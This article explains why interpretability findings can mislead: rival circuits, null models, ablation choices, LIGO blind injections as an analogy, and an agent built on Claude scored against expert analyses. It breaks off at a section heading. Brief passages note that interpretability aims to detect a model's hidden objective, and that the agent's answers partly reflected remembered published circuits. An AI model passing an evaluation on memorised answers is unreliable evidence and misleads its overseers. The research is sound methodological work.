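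On one account, P computes "not both" and Q computes "neither". Later neurons output 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, which is XOR. A rival account swaps the roles of P and Q. Both accounts are consistent and give the right output on all four inputs, but they differ on what P represents. On the input 01, for example, P is on according to the first account and off according to the second.

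A critic could reply that both accounts are crude, and that P and Q each encode how many inputs are 1. That would resolve this conflict, but it requires variables with three values, which the search excluded. Other conflicts don't involve cut-offs. In the same network, one algorithm fitted perfectly with the variable "at least one" placed in either of two neurons.

Rival explanations also arise when a network does the same thing twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability, gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1, so the output always equals X. A circuit with only A reproduces this perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B or with both. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because A and B are interchangeable.

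An intervention can separate these circuits. If researchers set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons is left. In general, let Z(μ) be the set of explanations that pass every test in a collection μ. If μ′ contains all those tests and some new ones, then

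Z(μ′) ⊆ Z(μ),

so adding tests can remove explanations but never add any. The difficulty is to know which tests to add. In the example the two pathways are known from the start, whereas in a large network researchers would have to find them, and a pathway may be active only in some contexts.

Interchange tests also depend on how researchers translate activations into an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) compared simple linear translations with more flexible ones that are themselves small neural networks. Sufficiently flexible translations gave near-perfect interchange accuracy even for models that could not do the task. Such a translation can itself do the computation that the explanation attributes to the model. With linear translations, accuracy came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. The linear result looks more sensible, but it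 depends on the assumption that the model stores its variables as directions in its activations.

### Do language models have rival explanations?

XOR networks are far simpler than language models, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in larger networks. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could connect to each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

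Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, as in the induction example. They ran the same search method on sequences of rare words, common words and words in between, three times each, and got 75 circuits.

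Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, which researchers would usually take as a sign of different mechanisms. But connections found only with rare words also helped on common ones, and in every model except the smallest, a core that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

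Rival circuits are not always harmless. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found a worse case by varying the method of analysis. The study used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and a much-studied task in which the model must name the right person, for instance "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale searched for circuits using thousands of combinations of settings, all from published software, and turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the computation happens and how widely it is spread. Mahale wanted to see whether such statements could serve in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

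Of the combinations, 7,561 yielded a statement. Two of these combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to late layers. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale held size constant and compared only the layers named, statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs. For random circuits of the same sizes, they differed in 38.2% of pairs, so the search results are not purely random. Two competent analysts could still publish opposite conclusions.

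Mahale also found that the circuits, which had different connections, did not behave alike. Their agreement was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies' results may differ because Makou and colleagues kept one search method and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale changed the method. The studies also used different tasks and models, and Mahale's covers only one task and one model.

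Individual neurons can be redundant as well. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote them with their activations from the first step alone ("which country?"). This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("France") to the final answer ("Paris"). Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

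Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The full group changed the preferred answer for 28 question-and-model pairs. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. A paper that presented either subset as the mechanism would have had a successful intervention and a successful control as evidence.

### Null models

A null model is a system known to lack the mechanism that researchers are looking for. If a method finds the mechanism there anyway, the result is a false positive. Interpretability researchers borrowed their best-known example from brain imaging.

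In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested 8,064 small volumes of the scan, called voxels, for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. Sixteen voxels passed the usual threshold of p < 0.001, several of them clustered inside the brain cavity.

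With that threshold, about eight of the 8,064 voxels should pass by chance. Once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none did. Such corrections were already standard in the software, but many researchers left them out. Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of the 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an early transformer language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found many patterns in its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations, and it predicted the sentiment better than chance. Anyone who saw only these results might conclude that the network represents sentiment.

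Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, as it did with the salmon. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it isn't due to chance. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so the probe can tell "wonderful" from "awful" and learn which words go with good reviews. Only the probe has learned about sentiment, because the network was never trained.

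The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Researchers apply the same method to B random networks and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 random networks does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

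In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin on sentiment, but no layer was significantly better than the 100 random networks. This probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment. The result does not prove that BERT ignores sentiment either, and its later layers did show a growing advantage. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

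### Randomised saliency maps

Researchers had used random weights to test explanations of image classifiers several years earlier. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and watched how the maps changed.

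When random weights replaced the network's trained ones, maps made from the plain gradient changed, as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer. But two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps as before. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained model.

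In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which could only be learned by memorising them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. A person looking at the highlighted pixels would have found the explanation plausible, although the classifier had learned nothing about what distinguishes one digit from another.

Later work found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network than for the trained one.

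Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient in a different test, which hides the highlighted regions and measures how far the classifier's score falls. They give two reasons why the randomisation test gives a different result. First, it favours maps that change a lot, and a map of pure noise changes the most. Second, a faithful map should not change completely, because the upper layers can only use what the lower layers respond to. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, for example, a faithful map will leave it out both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

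If a method produces the same maps when every weight in the classifier is random, those maps cannot show what the classifier learned, and nothing in the later work changes that. Binder and colleagues rightly object to using this randomization test alone to rank or reject methods, since a method that produced random noise would rank first.

### A null model has to match the claim

A random network is only one possible null model, and different null models suit different questions. *Dead Salmons* trained probes on a Pythia model to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. For comparison, it randomised most of the model but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each token. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers gave a small but clear improvement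 over the embeddings. Much of the information about location was therefore present before any layer had processed the names.

For circuits, the natural comparison is with random circuits in the same model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned this comparison into formal tests. In one of them, the null hypothesis is that a circuit is less faithful than 90% of random circuits, and the circuit passes if the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. Passing shows that the circuit matters more than most arbitrary parts of the model.

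Passing a comparison with random parts of the network doesn't show what a circuit does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs. Removing these shared MLPs did more damage than removing random parts of the same size, so they passed the comparison. But parts that turn up in the circuits for unrelated tasks explain little about how the model performs any one of them.

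Yavuz found a similar gap with questions about capital cities. The model chose between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for new questions, and by the usual standards it would be good evidence that the selected neurons help the model recall capitals.

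Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals instead of zeros, and the answer's lead stayed the same. The neurons had almost the same activation whatever the question was. The model depends on that constant signal, but there is no sign that it carries information about Paris. The comparison with random neurons had tested whether this group matters more than others, but testing the claim about what the group represents required a comparison between questions.

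### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such failures into four kinds, which need different remedies.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, random seed or settings, or on many uncorrected tests | Repeated runs, error bars and corrections |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly | Reporting how much error remains |
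| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More discriminating interventions, or reporting every explanation that fits |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The researchers measured something other than what they claim | Null models chosen to match the claim |

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. The uncorrected correlations are estimation error. Treating a probe's accuracy as proof that the network computes sentiment is a mismatch, because the probe measures only whether the information is available. The capital-city neurons are another mismatch, because neurons can matter to an answer without representing its content.

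Null models are best at catching mismatches. They can also expose some estimation errors, since a procedure that produces too many false positives will produce them on a dead salmon as well. They are little help with misspecification, because an explanation can beat a random network and still fit badly. The paper measures that failure separately. If D is the error of an explanation e on a test q, its overall error is the average

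L(e) = E[D(q, e)]

over the tests of interest. If even the lowest value of L among all permitted explanations is high, the right explanation may be of a kind that the researchers did not consider.

No null model of this sort removes non-identifiability. In the network with two copies of its input, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both fit perfectly, and both would beat a random circuit. Mahale's circuits were more stable than random ones but still led to opposite statements. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help either, because the competing explanations predict the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who cannot tell the candidates apart report all of them. For the small network, that means reporting that either pathway is sufficient.

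In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest explanation, as is commonly suggested, did not single out one explanation. They also ask whether it would be reasonable to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

### Is it enough to predict and control?

Some researchers reply that a single correct explanation isn't necessary. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and change what a network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position, and Méloux and colleagues discuss it as one response to their results.

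In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that intervening on a direction in a model's activations can switch on a pathway that the model does not normally use. The output then changes as predicted, even though the explanation misrepresents how the model works. Wu and colleagues defended the method, partly on the grounds that its explanations still allow prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once each side says what it wants from an explanation.

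If two explanations of a network made the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, we wouldn't need to choose between them. Classical mechanics offers some support for this view. Its two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

Rival explanations of networks usually agree only on the tests that someone has run. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the two-pathway network from ever outputting 1, and has an explanation with zero circuit error that names A as the circuit. The engineer removes A, but the network still outputs 1 through B. The pragmatic standard reveals this mistake, which circuit error alone would not have revealed, but only because the engineer tried the change that mattered.

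A wrong explanation can also predict a neuron's activity perfectly on the sentences used to test it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes an imaginary translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is biased, but if it detects men, the model is translating correctly. Both explanations predict the neuron's activity perfectly on sentences like those in the training data. Telling them apart requires a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

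Real interventions have failed outside the setting where researchers developed them. The same paper cites work from 2024 in which researchers used a sparse autoencoder on chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. Other interventions have succeeded. A model got better at programming problems that needed regular expressions, a notation for searching text, when researchers strengthened features related to them. That improvement was the goal, and it would have been useful even if the description of the features was wrong.

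The pragmatic view works well where people can check the result they care about. It turns "this circuit computes X" into a claim about specific inputs, specific interventions and an acceptable error, which others can refute in much the same way as a claim of robustness. People who take this view still need null models, because a random network might score just as well on a test of usefulness. They also give up the claim that the network really works as described.

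That concession matters little when fixing a programming assistant, but a great deal when someone wants to know whether a model has a hidden objective. The important predictions then are about situations that researchers cannot safely create. An explanation that has predicted everything so far may have a rival that has predicted it equally well but predicts different behavior in those situations. Researchers usually look inside a model to choose between such rivals before the situation arises, and they cannot make that choice from a record of successful predictions elsewhere.

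## What is the experimenter's regress, and where does it appear in interpretability?

The experimenter's regress is a circle in which researchers judge a result by the instrument and the instrument by its result. It can arise when scientists look for something nobody has detected before. The sociologist Harry Collins described it in *Changing Order* (1985), using the search for gravitational waves as an example. Interpretability researchers face a version of it when they test a method for finding circuits against circuits that people found with similar methods.

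### Weber's detections

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space-time that general relativity predicts. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with a large aluminium bar that should vibrate when a wave passes. Other disturbances also make a bar vibrate, so Weber compared two bars in different places and looked for peaks in vibration that occurred in both at once. In 1969 he claimed to have detected about seven peaks a day.

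Other physicists were sceptical, partly because a universe that produced so much gravitational radiation would soon burn itself up. Six other experiments found no waves, but this did not settle the matter. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar slides on Collins's chapter, points out that Weber criticised all six, and that his own critics found fault with five of them.

Collins had also studied scientists who were building a new type of laser. The lasers were hard to get working, but nobody doubted that one which could vaporise concrete worked. Weber's field had no such clear sign that a detector worked. Whether the faulty detector was one that found no waves or one that found seven a day depended on whether the waves existed at the strength he claimed.

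When Collins asked physicists how they judged one another's experiments, their reasons included the experimenter's personality and nationality, the size of the laboratory and the prestige of the university. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish which results were valid. Feiten questions that inference because physicists might mention such things even when they also have scientific reasons. Collins (2011) recalls in *Gravity's Ghost* that by about 1975 no one else believed Weber had seen the waves, but that Weber never changed his mind before his death in 2000.

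### Did calibration break the circle?

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, thinks physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results. He gives them in *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he wrote with Slobodan Perovic. Weber's critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's findings. They had also calibrated their detectors with artificial pulses of known energy, which the detectors registered. Weber's method of analysis failed to detect such pulses, whether he or his critics used it.

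Weber suggested that real waves produced longer pulses than expected, and that his method was better at finding long ones. But the critics had searched for long pulses too, and had run Weber's method on their own data without finding anything.

Some of the evidence against Weber did not depend on knowing what gravitational waves look like. He admitted that an error in his computer program had produced false coincidences between his detectors. He also reported coincidences between two sets of data that were in fact recorded four hours apart. A wave reaching both detectors at once could not have caused those coincidences, so his procedure was producing false positives whether or not the waves existed. Similarly, warning signs can reveal that an attack on an image classifier is weak without anyone knowing how robust the classifier is.

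Collins replies that calibration works only if people accept that the artificial signal resembles the real one. Weber's critics had calibrated with electrostatic pulses. One physicist objected that a pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar, and tried to calibrate a detector with a small rotating bar. On a web page about the chapter, Collins adds that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting both substitutes. He also denies arguing that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

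Franklin accepts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that this case is unusual, because in most experiments the artificial signal is clearly adequate. His position is therefore closer to Collins's than their dispute suggests. Collins is right that no calibration could have forced Weber to give up. But the critics' checks relied on different assumptions, so defending Weber's results would have meant explaining away each check separately.

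### Blind injections

Physicists later used artificial signals in a more demanding test. The LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy use lasers to measure tiny movements of mirrors. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how LIGO moves these mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave, which tests everything from the instrument to the final analysis. In a blind injection, a small team does this without telling the analysts. The rules described in *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) allowed the team to inject nothing, so the analysts could not assume there was a signal to find.

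One early injection exposed a gap in the procedure. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that the injection came during high seismic activity at one observatory, and a rule for excluding noisy data removed it. The analysts learned about the injection before they had searched the excluded data for strong candidates, so they never had to judge it blind.

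The most famous injection came on 16 September 2010. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*, the analysts calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence only once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient, before learning in March 2011 that the signal was fake.

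The physicists found the signal, but their reading of it did not match what the injection team had intended. They identified two merging black holes, whereas the team had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole, and they placed the source in a different part of the sky. Within hours it became clear that the mistakes were in the injection. The team had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a wrong sign for one detector. The physicists could establish that the answer key was wrong because they could inspect the software that had produced it.

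Secrecy also helped prevent wishful thinking. LIGO (2017) noted in the slides for a talk that because a signal might be fake, every scientist had a reason to doubt whatever they already believed. Riles, a member of the collaboration, realised what the strong signal of September 2015 might be only after the injection team confirmed that it had injected nothing.

A blind injection tests whether analysts would find a wave of the expected shape, but not whether real waves have that shape, so Collins's question about the substitute remains. Physicists could answer that question by appealing to general relativity, which predicts the shape and already had other evidence supporting it. Interpretability has no comparable theory of what the circuits in a trained network should look like.

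### Hand-found circuits as the answer key

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, a program that finds circuits automatically. It starts at the model's output and works backwards through the connections between heads and MLPs. At each connection, it replaces the activation passing along it with the one from a "corrupted" input, such as the same sentence with different names. Let G be the full model, H the circuit so far and D the difference between their predictions. The program deletes the connection for good if

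D(G, H without the connection) − D(G, H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC mostly against circuits that people had found by hand in earlier studies. They counted a selected connection as correct if it was in the hand-found circuit and as a false positive if it was not. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and all of them were in the hand-found circuit.

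This is good evidence that ACDC can save researchers a great deal of work. It is weaker evidence that the circuits are right, because the earlier researchers also found them by patching. Conmy and colleagues describe a common workflow in those studies that ends with a long series of patching experiments, which ACDC automates. If patching misses a pathway, both ACDC's circuit and the earlier researchers' circuit may leave it out, and ACDC will still score well. ACDC's score also drops when it includes a real connection that the researchers missed.

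Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are "not 100% reliable" as ground truth, since they probably include unnecessary connections and lack some important ones. But some disagreements were plainly due to errors in the program, ACDC, which tended to miss heads that people had already found to work against the correct answer.

Later work gave more reason to doubt the answer key. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. Two of the circuits failed on ordinary examples of their own tasks. One was for indirect object identification (IOI), which is naming the right person in a sentence about Mary and John. The other was for the docstring task, which is completing the documentation of a Python function.

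*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024) compares two methods of searching for circuits. Both found circuits that overlapped heavily with reference circuits, but one method's circuits were more faithful. The paper concludes that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

### How the ablation changes the score

Measuring faithfulness directly avoids the hand-made key, but the result depends on the intervention. When researchers disable everything outside a circuit, they have to replace the removed activations with something. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes four common options: zeros, random noise, an average over many inputs, and the value from another input.

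*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. An average, or a value from another input, stays closer to the model's normal activations. It also preserves whatever the inputs have in common. If every prompt in the set calls for a name, the average keeps the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to work out which one. With zeros, the circuit might also have to work out that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

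Miller and colleagues identify six choices that researchers must make, including the replacement value. Others include whether to replace a head's whole output or only what it sends to particular later components, and whether to do so at every token. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

For IOI, the usual score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model favour the right name:

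score = 100 × (circuit's score for the right name − its score for the wrong name) / (the same difference for the full model).

If the full model favours "Mary" by 4 points and the circuit by 3, the circuit scores 75%. The researchers who found the IOI circuit reported 87%. In an online summary, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller and colleagues say they could reproduce this figure only with averages over about four prompts, and that larger samples gave higher scores. They suspect that averages over so few prompts push the model towards particular wrong answers instead of just removing information. The order of the names in the sentence also affected the score.

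Other differences are much larger. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) scored its circuits by replacing activations with values from corrupted prompts. When the researchers used averages instead, docstring circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. Makou and colleagues found that apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection from a circuit's components instead of only those the search had selected.

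The ablation method can also determine which circuit researchers find. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that derives formulas from data. For addition and multiplication, replacing activations with averages produced circuits with no components.

Some methods are less sensitive to the choice of replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify backup heads, which take over a job when researchers remove the heads that normally do it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ablating single heads scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement value. A method designed to reveal backups scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four values tested.

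Researchers can also choose a test that is easier to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used averages for its ablations, and reports that even one of the two conditions of a stricter test, causal scrubbing, was much harder to satisfy. The researchers argue that the loss of faithfulness is acceptable. Readers can judge that only if a paper states exactly which ablation it used, as this one does.

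### An AI agent marked against human experts

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem at a later step, explaining what each part of an already known circuit does. They built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 language model. For each head or MLP in a circuit, the agent received example prompts and tools for viewing attention, patching activations and translating activations into likely next words. It proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and repeated the process until it settled on a description. Claude then grouped the components with similar functions.

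The answer key consisted of six published circuit analyses. Two covered IOI, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four covered acronyms, the colours of objects, tracking what is in each box, and the task with years. The circuits had between 8 and 64 heads, and the human researchers had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups.

Haklay and colleagues used three metrics. To measure component functionality accuracy, they had another language model, GPT-5, match the agent's description of each component to one of the human descriptions for that circuit. The score is the share of components that GPT-5 placed in the same group as the human researchers had.

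Cluster functionality accuracy does the same for the descriptions of whole groups. If the agent forms m groups K₁ to Kₘ, the score is

(1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Kⱼ|) Σ over c in Kⱼ of 1[ŷ(c) = y(c)],

where y(c) is the human group for component c and ŷ(c) is the one that the judge chose. Suppose the agent forms one group of four heads and one of two. If the judge's choice is right for three of the four and for both of the two, the score is (3/4 + 1)/2, or 87.5%.

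The third metric, component assignment accuracy, does not use the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the human groups to maximize their agreement, then calculates the share of components that the agent and the humans placed in matching groups.

By these measures, the agent did fairly well but usually fell short of perfect agreement. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis. A simpler system, in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered in one pass, did about as well. The metrics score only the final answer, not the tests the agent ran on new prompts to check its hypotheses.

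Some disagreements pointed to problems in the published analyses. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent did not find this pattern consistently. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. In the box task, both systems found several heads that did not consistently match the published description.

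### Memory and guesswork

Agreement with the experts was not always good evidence either. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads and their functions from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. The ordinary results would not have revealed the problem, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms, and its answers contained mistakes.

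Even when Claude did not appear to know a paper, it could often guess the findings. Without running experiments, it proposed an algorithm for the box task much like the published one. Researchers have studied only a few such tasks in detail, and each has a limited number of plausible explanations.

To find out whether Claude was using the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its IOI experiments. They gave it

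(1 − α) × the real result + α × a shuffled result,

and raised α from 0 to 1. Accuracy changed little up to about 0.7 and then fell sharply. If Claude had relied on memory alone, it should have done almost as well with pure noise. The flat part is harder to interpret. Claude may have been relying partly on memory, but the real pattern may also have remained visible. With α at 0.5, for example, a word with a true probability of 0.8 would still show at least 0.4.

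### A measure without experts

Haklay and colleagues propose a substitute that needs no human descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's output very little. They swap the weights that decide where each head attends (KQ), and separately those that decide what it writes to the residual stream (OV). The distance between two heads is

½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

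where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's predictions change.

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. A head's silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the other heads in its group and b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The average score over all heads lies between −1 and 1, and a higher average means a better grouping. Haklay and colleagues report this average for five of the six analyses.

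| Analysis | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups beat the agent's average in every case. The agent's best run beat the experts' groups in three cases, but that comparison favours the agent because its best run was chosen from many using the same score.

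The comparison with random groups shows that the measure detects some structure. Haklay and colleagues also point out that groupings with better silhouette scores tended to agree more closely with the experts, except for IOI in Pythia-160M. This second argument reintroduces some of the circularity, because it supports the new measure by its agreement with the analyses it was meant to replace.

The measure also assumes that heads with the same job are interchangeable. If two such heads read from different directions in the residual stream, swapping them would do damage. The measure scores only the grouping, so a system could group the heads perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept that does not solve all the problems they found.

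### Who is wrong when agent and expert disagree?

A score based on published analyses counts every disagreement as the agent's mistake. This can be unfair, as with head 2.6, but one doubtful label does not show that the agent is more reliable than the experts, and the silhouette scores generally favour the experts. In some cases the agent and the experts may both be right, but about different inputs. The 150 examples came from general text, whereas the published label came from an analysis of IOI. The head might attend to the previous token more regularly on IOI prompts, although the agent's experiments, which began with such prompts, did not show this consistently.

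Part of the dispute is about what the label means. If "previous-token head" means that the head attends most to the previous token in most cases on ordinary text, the 42% figure refutes it. If it means that the head does this on IOI prompts, someone has to count again on those prompts. Attention weights can be read directly from the model, so anyone can settle the question once both sides agree on the inputs and the required share.

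Claims about what a head contributes to the answer are harder to settle because they rest on interventions. It helps to test them with methods that are unlikely to share the same error. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, gives the example of dots in a cell that look the same under several kinds of microscope. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if instruments that work on different physical principles all produced the same false image. Zero ablation and mean ablation are less independent than those microscopes because both overwrite activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

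Researchers can also test an agent or a search method on a network whose circuit they know by construction, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests. If the circuit is new and unpublished, the agent cannot have memorised it. This test is the counterpart of calibration, and Collins's objection applies to it too. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two small networks whose circuits were known. It recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with values from corrupted inputs. Conmy and colleagues still generally prefer values from other inputs, because more interpretability projects have used them.

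## How are transformers built so that their circuit is known?

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, produced the two small networks on which Conmy and colleagues could test ACDC against a known circuit. It turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, where an ordinary compiler would produce machine instructions. The person who wrote the program therefore knows which attention head or MLP performs each step.

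Networks compiled in this way look very different from trained ones, so researchers have also trained networks in the usual way while forcing specific components to carry out specific steps of a program. The weights of these networks look more ordinary, but their designers know less about what happens inside them.

### A programming language for transformers

Tracr takes a program written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP variable has one value for each position in the program's input. On the input "hello", the variable *tokens* holds the letters h, e, l, l, o, and *indices* holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

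An elementwise operation computes each position's new value from values at the same position. For example, multiplying *indices* by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. Elementwise operations correspond to an MLP, which also treats each position separately.

A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. The select step makes a grid showing which positions each position will read from. Suppose the input has three letters, so *indices* is 0, 1, 2, and the program selects every index smaller than the matching number in the list 1, 0, 2. The grid is

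1 0 0
0 0 0
1 1 0

Each row represents a position that is reading, and each column represents a position it might read from. Only index 0 is smaller than 1, so the first row has a single 1. No index is smaller than 0, so the second row is empty. The aggregate step then averages the values at the selected positions. If the three positions hold 10, 20 and 30, the result is 10, 0 and 15.

The empty row is a problem for a real attention head, whose weights always add up to 1. Tracr solves it by starting every input with an extra beginning-of-sequence token, which a head attends to when the program selects nothing else. Tracr also doesn't let programs join two selections with "and" or "or", since attention heads have no natural equivalent. Programmers can rewrite any such program to avoid these combinations.

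### Six steps from program to weights

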